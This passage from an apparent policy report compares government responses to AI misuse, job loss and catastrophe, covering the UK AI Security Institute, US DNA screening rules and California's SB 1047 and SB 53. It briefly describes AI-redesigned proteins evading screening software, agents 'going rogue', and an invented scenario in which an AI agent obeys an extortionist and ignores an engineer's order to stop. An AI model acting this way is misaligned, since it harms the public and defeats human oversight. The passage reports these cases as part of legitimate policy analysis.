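The United Kingdom renamed an existing institution to reflect the misuse frame. Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test the most capable AI models. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would form a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

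Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which only partly conflicts with the promise of a "renewed focus". In *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name described what the team had always worked on, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance through a competition for projects to make AI fairer. Although he used the statement to justify the misuse frame, he also drew on the catastrophe frame when he warned, citing an international scientific review, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

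Outside critics took the change more seriously. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that wants AI to benefit society, saw a pivot from "safety" to "national security" (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the partnership with military scientists, arguing that AI systems used in defence have security weaknesses of their own.

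After its name change, the UK's AI Security Institute gained a team for criminal misuse, but it also kept working on risks that don't involve criminals. In July 2025 it launched an international fund, initially worth about £15 million, for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now gives its mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broader than security.

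The institute also remained well funded. Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million and says the government gave it £240 million in 2025. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. That October the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years of its usual budget.

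The institute qualifies as a long-term safeguard because the government pays for staff and tests now to reduce harm that may come years later. But the misuse frame didn't lead to its creation, so this case shows at most that a government can adopt the frame without dismantling a safeguard it already has. The frame may not explain the new funding either. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the October package to recent security incidents involving AI models, which might have led the Treasury to provide the money however the government framed the risk.

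The promise to deal with bias elsewhere has fared less well. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government announced it would abolish Kyle's former department and redistribute its work. Responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and is a powerful home for security work. Work on bias may have found a good home too, but narrowing the institute's remit is harmless only if another body takes on the work it leaves out.

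### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory can buy DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and posts it. Careful suppliers first compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. AI makes this harder because it can help design sequences that are dangerous but look unfamiliar. (Some laws on the most capable AI models also cover help with weapons, but catastrophe was a larger part of the case for them.)

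In nucleic acid screening, the misuse frame predates modern AI. Researchers showed in 2002 that they could synthesise poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening since then as "a progression of reactive steps" by government and industry. In 2009, the Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, with the stated aim of reducing the risk from "individuals with ill intent".

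President Biden's executive order on AI led to a stronger measure, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued in April 2024. Under the framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screened their orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gave 26 April 2025 as the expected start date for this requirement. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered the government to revise or replace the framework.

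The replacement was due that summer but arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, so for a year and a half the old rule still existed but was not properly in force. The new policy is stricter, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will verify the screening software and test suppliers by trying to get past their screening. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

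These rules fully apply from October 2027. Suppliers have to check orders and keep records for at least eight years, and this work comes before the main benefit, which is preventing a possible attack. That makes the policy a long-term safeguard, though a fragile one. It covers only people who take federal money, a later president can change it, and NIST's duties depend on available funds. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* article, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money in time.

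The policy also needs upkeep. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study which found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the screening software in computer tests. Companies fixed the flaw before the study appeared, but someone will have to pay for future fixes too.

A law would be harder to undo. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 that would make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers. The House has a similar bill, but neither was law when the new policy came out.

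The misuse frame probably helped DNA synthesis screening survive a change of president. Biden's officials presented it as part of AI policy and Trump's as part of biological research policy, but in both cases the danger was somebody obtaining a pathogen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes screening's political momentum partly to rare bipartisan agreement on national security. It also lists industry support, which is a serious rival explanation. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, asks for enforceable rules because firms that skip screening can take orders from firms that pay for it. Few AI safeguards have companies lobbying for them for this reason.

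The table applies the three-property test to all of these measures.

| Measure | Starts to work | Stays useful | Costs and benefits | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on publishing intimate images | On signing | Years | Arrive together | Fix |
| US takedown duty | A year after signing | Years, one image at a time | Arrive together | Fix, narrowly |
| EU ban on AI systems that make such images | Four months after entry into force | Years | Mostly arrive together | Fix |
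| UK institute | Already running when renamed | While it has money and access to models | Costs first | Safeguard |
| US rule on buying DNA | In stages over 11 months | Years, if NIST keeps the screening up to date | Costs first | Safeguard |

The frame is the same in every row, so it can't explain why the responses differ. Whether the harm has already happened is a better guide. Victims of fake images could testify to legislators, who then acted on images already in circulation. There were no victims of an AI-designed virus to testify, and legislators responded to that danger with testing and screening. Three cases chosen for their prominence can't establish a rule, but a researcher testing how the misuse frame affects planning would need to compare misuse that has already hurt people with misuse that is still hypothetical.

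### Anthrax and pandemics

AI policy is too new to show how long these measures will last, but American policy on biological risk has a longer record. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people, killed five of them, put 32,000 people on preventive antibiotics, and led to more than $200 million in decontamination costs for postal buildings, according to the Hindustan Times.

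The US government treated biological risk as a terrorism problem. A 2002 law tightened controls on "select agents", which are listed dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that kept them had to register, and people who handled them had to pass a government security check. In 2004, Congress created Project BioShield and set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack. Hardly anyone else would buy a new anthrax vaccine, so companies needed to know years in advance that the government would buy it.

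From 2005, as bird flu spread in Asia, the same administration also planned for a natural pandemic. President Bush asked for $7.1 billion, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion in two emergency laws.

| | Biological risk as terrorism | Biological risk as natural pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Main early funding | About $5.6 billion for BioShield | About $6.1 billion for pandemic flu |
| How Congress provided it | One reserve for ten years | Two emergency laws within seven months |
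| Later funding | Yearly budgets | Smaller yearly budgets, with another burst in the 2009 flu pandemic |
| In place by 2020 | Select-agent controls, anthrax and smallpox vaccines | Flu vaccine factories and state plans, but depleted stocks of masks |

The two sums cover only the best-known programmes and leave out much of the research, so they are a poor measure of each frame's total cost. They do suggest that Congress was willing to spend on a similar scale under either frame. The timing differed more clearly, with Congress funding terrorism preparedness through a decade-long commitment and pandemic preparedness in bursts. That is the opposite of what one would expect if misuse framing made policy short-sighted.

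A long commitment can still be unwise. BioShield's first large contract, about $877 million for a new anthrax vaccine, collapsed in 2006 before the company had delivered anything. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine from one manufacturer had taken up nearly half the national stockpile's yearly budget for much of the previous decade. The manufacturer had lobbied hard for those purchases. Meanwhile, the stockpile never fully replaced the respirator masks it had handed out in the 2009 flu pandemic, and hospitals ran short when COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

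The terrorism frame had led officials to plan far ahead, but for too narrow a list of weapons. Anthrax vaccine, for example, does not protect against a coronavirus. Some of what officials bought was still useful for more than countering terrorism. The government had classed Ebola as a potential weapon, so it could use BioShield money to buy Ebola vaccines in 2017.

The two frames also merged, which makes it difficult to credit either one with the most useful agency to survive, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). Congress created BARDA in 2006 through the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which covered both attacks and natural outbreaks. The agency helps companies develop vaccines and drugs, and in 2020 it helped pay for several COVID-19 vaccines. Officials had adopted the model of a guaranteed buyer because of terrorism, and they extended it to natural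 diseases because of flu.

The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall makes a related argument about the new DNA policy. 王 reports that Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and that she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness for a pandemic of either natural or human origin.

### Harm with no malicious user

Looking for attackers can also distract governments from accidents. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Investigators later concluded that a military weapons programme had accidentally released it. In 2014, an American government laboratory failed to kill anthrax samples properly, and dozens of its staff may have been exposed to live bacteria. A programme against misuse can make accidents more likely, because more research on biological weapons means more people handling dangerous material.

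Security checks are weak protection against careless or malicious people whom an institution already trusts. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though a scientific panel later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, a supplier checking for suspicious customers would have had no reason to turn him away.

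Safeguards against deliberate misuse can also prevent some accidents. A DNA supplier that screens orders will catch a dangerous sequence whether the customer ordered it deliberately or by mistake. Similarly, if an institute tests an AI model and finds that it can break into computer networks, the developer can restrict that ability, which reduces the danger from both criminals and a model acting against its instructions.

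This works only when intended and unintended harms depend on the same ability, and many of AI's harms don't. For example, a wrongful arrest like Robert Williams's or a round of layoffs can happen without a malicious user. A government could test every model for its usefulness to terrorists and still miss these harms.

British ministers have begun to fill one of these gaps. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million in the October budget for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. These incidents may involve no malicious user. The government kept the word "security" but widened what it covers, much as American officials did when they put Ebola on a list of weapons. The unit could be part of a long-term safeguard if it keeps records that help developers prevent further incidents, rather than a short-term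 fix that only cleans up after each one.

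## What do governments do when they see AI risk as economic disruption?

In parliaments around the world, politicians who present AI as a threat to work tend to propose regulation, and very few propose income support for people who lose their jobs. Several American bills from 2026 would offer such support, in some cases automatically once unemployment passed a set level. An automatic benefit can protect people against future job losses.

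### Finding the speeches

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, leaving out procedural remarks. They searched these for words about AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 speeches. They then used a preview version of Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology to work. They also used the model to label each speech's diagnosis (threat, opportunity or both) and up to two of the scheme's four responses.

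To check the model, the lead human coder classified 538 speeches. The model and the coder agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. For the responses, the model's F1 score was 0.88, where 1 would mean it found every label the coder had assigned and added no others. A second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. On these, agreement about relevance fell to 85.8% and the F1 score for responses fell to 0.83.

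That is accurate enough for broad comparisons. The researchers also did not give the model the speaker's party family or the study's hypotheses, although a speech often reveals the speaker's party anyway. The keyword search is a weaker point, because any speech it missed never reached the model.

Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to just under 0.6% in the first four months of 2026.

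### What politicians propose

The table shows how often each response came up, and the largest topic within it.

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Largest topic, as a share of that response |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, media and creative work (36.1%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling employees (45.6%) |
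| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%) |

Most speeches that proposed investment presented AI as a source of growth and didn't use the economic disruption frame, so the first row doesn't show what politicians do when they fear for jobs. Speeches that presented AI as a threat leaned strongly towards regulation, while those that presented it as an opportunity overwhelmingly favoured investment. This link between diagnosis and remedy is much as Benford and Snow would expect, but politicians rarely propose compensation, whichever diagnosis they offer.

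Parties discussed AI and work at similar rates but described it very differently. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches, and as a threat in about a third. Social democrats presented it as a threat about as often as an opportunity.

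Their remedies followed a similar order. The radical left mostly proposed regulation, the greens split evenly between regulation and investment, and social democrats still leaned towards investment. All proposed training at similar rates, probably because training suits both a party that wants faster adoption and one that wants to protect workers from it.

Earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support radical right parties, which gives these parties a reason to warn about job losses. Surprisingly, they instead talked about AI much as conservatives did. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national strength and the danger of falling behind fit the radical right's usual message better than workplace regulation does. The competition frame may therefore have displaced the economic disruption frame.

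Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to propose investment, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year. Opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation, so the politicians who use the economic disruption frame most tend to have the least power to act on it.

A party that already wants to invest in AI has a good reason to call it an opportunity, so none of this shows that the framing caused the policy.

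### Why so little compensation?

Political economists have usually expected governments to compensate workers threatened by new technology. In the standard account, these workers want insurance against losing their income, and parties compete to offer it through unemployment benefits or redistribution. If AI followed this pattern, compensation should have been one of the main responses.

Coding errors can't explain why compensation comes up so rarely. The researchers counted only 125 mentions, and even if the model had missed another 125, the share would still have been below 5%.

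Chueri and Törnberg's explanation is that politicians began arguing about AI before many people had lost jobs to it. Laid-off workers can organise and demand money, but there may not yet be enough of them to do so. Parties can already disagree about whether to speed up AI or restrain it.

This is plausible, but the method may also have missed some proposals for compensation. A politician can call for higher unemployment benefits without mentioning AI, and her speech would then not be among the 5,317. Politicians in countries with generous benefits may see no need to propose anything new. The speeches also end in April 2026, before the American bills that offer the most support to people who lose their jobs. The 2.3% figure comes from an early stage of the debate, and Chueri and Törnberg say that visible job losses could make compensation more prominent.

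### How citizens respond to warnings about jobs

Voters might want compensation even if politicians rarely mention it. Several experiments have tested this, all with members of the public.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In a group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Reading an invented political statement predicting that AI and automation would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points.

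The pessimistic statement had less effect on which remedy people chose. It raised support for taxing robots more than an optimistic statement did, but both raised support for redistribution and education by similar amounts. Each statement also ended by promising matching policies, such as protection for workers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the promised policies.

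Two other experiments found that people who felt threatened by technology wanted to restrain it. Battiston and colleagues describe one in which workers watched videos of language models doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In an earlier Spanish experiment, information about technological risks raised support for slowing technology but not for compensation. These results fit the parliamentary speeches better than they fit the standard account.

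People who use AI themselves may react differently from people who read warnings about it. For *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age Britons with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. All of them improved an email, judged two texts and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

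Using ChatGPT raised participants' support for government-provided training by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, but did not make them more worried about losing their own jobs. Support for unemployment benefits and for a government job guarantee rose by 0.13 and 0.14 points, but these differences are more likely to be due to chance. Haslberger and colleagues think participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but became more concerned about other people.

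Another possible explanation is that what ChatGPT wrote about universal basic income influenced some participants' views on social policy. Participants judged two texts arguing for and against a basic income, and one group did so with ChatGPT's help. A replication with a text on an unrelated subject could rule out this explanation.

Using the technology made the same people about 8 points less likely to say that the government should limit some forms of AI, whereas warnings in the other experiments tended to raise support for restrictions. Ministers might therefore want different laws after seeing an impressive demonstration than after meeting laid-off translators, though nobody has tested this on ministers.

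In a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that AI would replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. Menon's university, UC Merced, reports in *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) that the forecasts, taken together, raised concern about unemployment but didn't change support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones.

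UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast clearly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that this forecast may have seemed more credible than one of imminent upheaval. The difference in results between the dates could also be due to chance. The experiment gives little evidence that politicians can win votes for worker protection simply by predicting job losses sooner. The experiment may be worth repeating now that many more people have used AI at work.

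### Investment and the laid-off worker

Investment and training are long-term safeguards only if they reduce harm. A research programme, for example, may bring benefits for decades without doing so. Most of the investment that parliaments discuss is meant to expand the use of AI, and it could even lead to layoffs sooner.

Training is closer to a safeguard, but it can come too late or be too demanding for the people it is meant to help. Suppose an American translator loses her job in March and starts a one-year course in April. Her unemployment benefits run out after 26 weeks, around September, when she is only halfway through the course. Unless she has savings, she will probably have to drop out and take whatever job she can find. A government that offers training without compensation may therefore help mainly people who could already afford to retrain.

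Chueri and Törnberg's figures give a rough idea of how little of the debate concerns workers like her. Reskilling employees makes up about 9% of all the responses mentioned, and safeguards against job displacement about 6%. With compensation, that comes to less than a fifth. The rest includes schools, copyright, research and national growth. (The topics come from an automatic grouping that the researchers used only to interpret their results, so these percentages are approximate.)

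### From speeches to bills

Legislators often propose requiring employers to give notice before AI-related layoffs. National Law Review's *California Legislature Proposes 90-Day Layoff Notice Requirement Due to Employer's AI Use* describes a state bill that would require 90 days' notice before AI eliminates 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is fewer. A Minnesota bill, covered in FOX 9's *AI replacement soft landing*, would combine the same notice with employer-paid retraining. In the Philippines, SunStar's *Bill seeks safeguards for workers displaced by AI* reports a proposal for six months' notice to the labour department and at least two months' separation pay.

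Like the takedown rule for fake images, these are short-term fixes. They deal with one layoff at a time and do little until an employer has decided to replace people.

In September 2026, California also limited dismissals that employers base on AI alone. The rule affects how a company decides to dismiss someone, but it doesn't necessarily save a job that AI has made unnecessary. It falls under the part of the economic disruption frame about worse work and control by software. That subject made up only 13% of the discussion of regulation in national parliaments.

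New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that is closer to a long-term safeguard. It would require all publicly traded companies, and any others with more than 50 employees, to report each year how many people they dismissed or hired because of AI, how many positions they left unfilled, and which tasks AI now performs. Like incident reports, these figures would become more useful as they accumulated. The governor had still not signed the bill in July, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

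Senator Michelle Hinchey's first version of the bill, from 2025, would also have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. She dropped the tax, leaving a reporting duty, because she had no clear answer when people asked where the money would go. The remedy changed even though the sponsor and the frame did not, which supports Jacobs's point that doubts about whether a policy will work can matter as much as beliefs about the danger.

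Senator Bernie Sanders took a more drastic approach. In October 2025, he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. A moratorium can start quickly, but it doesn't help anyone who has already lost a job. Whether it has lasting benefits depends on what the government does with the extra time. Data centres are also unpopular for other reasons, such as their electricity use, so people may support the bill without being worried about jobs.

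Other proposals in Congress resemble the parliamentary debate more closely. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, introduced by Senator Mark Warner, would set up a board to support training. Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley have also proposed a bill under which large companies and federal agencies would report layoffs related to AI. But World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the *New York Times*, says that the Warner-Hawley bill has stalled along with similar ones, as most Republicans follow President Trump's hands-off approach to AI.

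### Benefits that start automatically

Emergency unemployment payments are normally a short-term fix that a government passes into law after people have lost their jobs. A government can instead pass a law in advance with a trigger, which starts the payments without another vote when a published number, usually the unemployment rate, reaches a set level.

| Proposal | What sets it off | What happens |
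|---|---|---|
| Benefits bill from the pandemic | Unemployment of 5.5% | 13 more weeks of benefits |
| Senator Ron Wyden's bill, October 2026 | Unemployment of 8.5% | Up to 52 weeks of benefits instead of 26 |
| Representative Greg Casar's bill, August 2026 | Rising unemployment | A higher tax on AI companies and a larger jobs programme |
| Congressional candidate Alex Bores's "AI dividend" | A long fall in employment, lower wages in some sectors, or rising AI productivity without new jobs | Direct payments to citizens |

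The first row comes from Truthout, the next two from CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, and the last from ForkLog's *US Proposal for ‘AI Dividends’ to Citizens*.

Suppose AI causes a wave of layoffs in January and unemployment passes 8.5% in June. Without a trigger, Congress might start debating a bill in June and pass it the following spring, but people laid off in January would run out of benefits in July. With Wyden's trigger, they could keep claiming benefits while Congress debated what else to do, and our translator could finish her course.

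A trigger also makes it easier for legislators with very different expectations about AI to support the same bill. Suppose longer benefits would cost $100 billion in a severe downturn. A senator who sees a 2% chance of one in the next decade expects the law to cost about $2 billion, while one who sees a 40% chance expects $40 billion. The first can vote for the bill because it will probably cost nothing, and the second because it may well be needed.

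This makes the benefit a long-term safeguard in one important respect, because it covers harm that nobody has seen yet and remains available until a legislature repeals it. But a long-term safeguard also costs something now, and a trigger alone may only promise to spend money later. In *Unemployment Insurance Holding the Line*, the Economic Policy Institute, an American research organisation, describes unemployment insurance as a reserve that collects taxes in stable years and pays them out in downturns. A trigger backed by such a reserve would be a long-term safeguard in every respect. Without one, the government would have to fund the payments just after its tax revenue had fallen, and might be tempted to suspend them.

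Representative Casar's bill would collect money from the start. A summary by PolicyRisk gives initial tax rates of about 2% on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure use, and 3% on transactions. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, and child and elder care. Casar's office explains that the tax rate would rise with unemployment so that the jobs programme could grow as more people needed work. One weakness is that the tax on AI would also rise when a pandemic or a banking crisis, rather than AI, put people out of work.

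The bill also shows how a frame can affect which institution handles a problem. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to its education and workforce committee and its tax committee, so members who specialise in jobs and taxes will be the first to decide what happens to it.

The benefits trigger did not come from fear of AI, however. Senator Michael Bennet's office (2025) notes that American law already has a programme that adds weeks of benefits when unemployment is high. Wyden and Bennet have been trying to strengthen it since the pandemic. A union leader cited the 2020 recession in support of Bennet's 2023 version, according to *Bennet, Wyden, Beyer, Colleagues Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023). The next version was called the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). By October 2026, Wyden was presenting longer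 benefits as preparation for AI, which fits Kingdon's account of how existing proposals get attached to new problems.

Even a well-funded trigger can leave people without help. Only about one in four unemployed Americans receives benefits, according to *AI Is Changing Work*, a Common Dreams opinion article that argues for reform. Severe losses in a single occupation may also barely change the national unemployment rate. If the rate were 4.5% and an occupation with 2% of all workers lost half its jobs, unemployment would rise only to 5.5%, even if none of those people found other work. That is far below Wyden's threshold. Bores's indicators could detect such losses sooner, but officials would need data on how AI is affecting particular jobs, which New York wants employers to report.

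AI could also make most workers poorer without making them unemployed. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider a future where AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect labour's share of income to fall sharply, but whether unemployment rises depends partly on how many people will accept very low wages. If most do, the unemployment rate might never reach 8.5%. They argue that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently in that case are those that share out the income from capital such as computers and robots, for instance through a basic income funded by capital taxes.

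## What do governments do when they see AI risk as catastrophe?

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to stop companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a law that requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but lets them decide which models to release. In the UK, more than 100 parliamentarians have signed a statement about extinction risk, and their support has led to debates and proposed laws.

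### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, and its successor, SB 53, both apply to the most advanced AI models, which they identify mainly by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. The table compares how the two define disaster, using the final text of the vetoed bill in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the text of the later law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

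| | SB 1047: "critical harm" | SB 53: "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Mass casualties, with no number given | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help in making or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | A model attacks critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for an attack | A model carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight |
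| Other crimes | A model acts with limited oversight in a way that would be a crime for a person | A model acts with no meaningful oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Loss of control | Not listed separately | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Anything else | Other harms of similar severity | Nothing |

Both definitions set their thresholds far below extinction and far below the one in the survey of experts on 24 AI risks. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people.

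Both definitions also include weapons, which someone would have to make deliberately. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the two bills, defended SB 1047 in terms of misuse, telling the Californian broadcaster KQED that it dealt with "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. A researcher could therefore classify SB 1047 under catastrophe based on its definitions, or under misuse based on its sponsor's statements.

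SB 53 puts more emphasis on loss of control than SB 1047 did. It lists a model's evasion of human control separately and, unlike SB 1047, doesn't cover a person who carries out a cyberattack by following a model's instructions. In the invented blackout, an AI agent obeyed an extortionist and then ignored an engineer who told it to stop. If the blackout did $600 million of damage and killed nobody, it could have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047 but would be too small for SB 53. If it did $2 billion of damage, SB 53 might cover the agent's failure to stop, but probably not the original attack, because a person directed it.

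### From a ban on release to a duty to publish

SB 1047 lost some of its force before it reached the governor. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, let a developer make a "positive safety determination" only if it could reasonably exclude, with a margin for error, the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. The final bill dropped this test and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Maria Bustamante reports in a legal summary that Wiener also gave up a proposed Frontier Model Division in August 2024, on advice from industry. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate by 30 to 9.

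Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September but accepted much of the case for it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It also took no account of whether people were using a model for something risky. He pointed instead to more than a dozen bills against "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

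Newsom agreed that the state had to act early, but he signed only the bills that addressed harms he considered known. His choice is unusually direct evidence of how a policymaker with the power to decide responded to warnings of catastrophe.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it focused on the size of models, may not fully explain his veto. SB 53, which he later signed, also focuses on size. It uses the same computing threshold, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The two bills differ mainly in the duties they impose, so Newsom may have cared more about the burden on companies than his veto message suggests, especially since, as he noted, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Alternatively, the experts he consulted after the veto may have changed his mind about the threshold.

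In their June 2025 report, those experts recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. They warned that inaction could have very serious consequences if the most extreme predictions about AI turned out to be right. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out their recommendations with a "very light-touch approach". When Newsom signed it, he said the law protected communities while allowing the AI industry to thrive.

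| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | The same, for the largest companies |
| Release | Hold back any model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut models down promptly | None |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
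| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on these risks |
| Supervision | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). By the three-property test, the law is a long-term safeguard, because companies have to do the paperwork now and most of the benefit comes later, if at all. It requires the largest companies to regularly send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally, a duty with no direct equivalent in SB 1047. These summaries matter if a dangerous model could cause harm before its release.

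Some of the other cuts weaken SB 53 as a long-term safeguard. SB 1047 would have required companies to report incidents that raised the risk of critical harm even if nobody got hurt, such as a model acting without a user's request. SB 53 mostly limits reporting to incidents that cause death, injury or an actual catastrophe, except when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. If the agent in the blackout example had ignored the engineer for forty minutes in a test, with no damage or deception, SB 1047 might have required a report, but SB 53 probably would not. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and an AI reporting system that leaves most of them out will take longer to reveal a pattern.

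The maximum fines also fell. A model covered by SB 1047 cost at least $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have been at least $10 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which is what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours.

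Even so, the two bills had much in common. The blogger thezvi argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that SB 1047 mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 kept those requirements, which can impose some restraint. If a company's published plan rules out releasing a model that helps novices make a pathogen, releasing one anyway would break the law. However, the company can rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

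### The audit that came back

Proposals for independent audits show how a safeguard can outlast the bill that contained it. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026. An earlier version of SB 53 postponed them until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators were evidently willing to plan at least four years ahead. They then removed the audits, along with several other provisions, to address opponents' concerns. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, two years before the date California abandoned.

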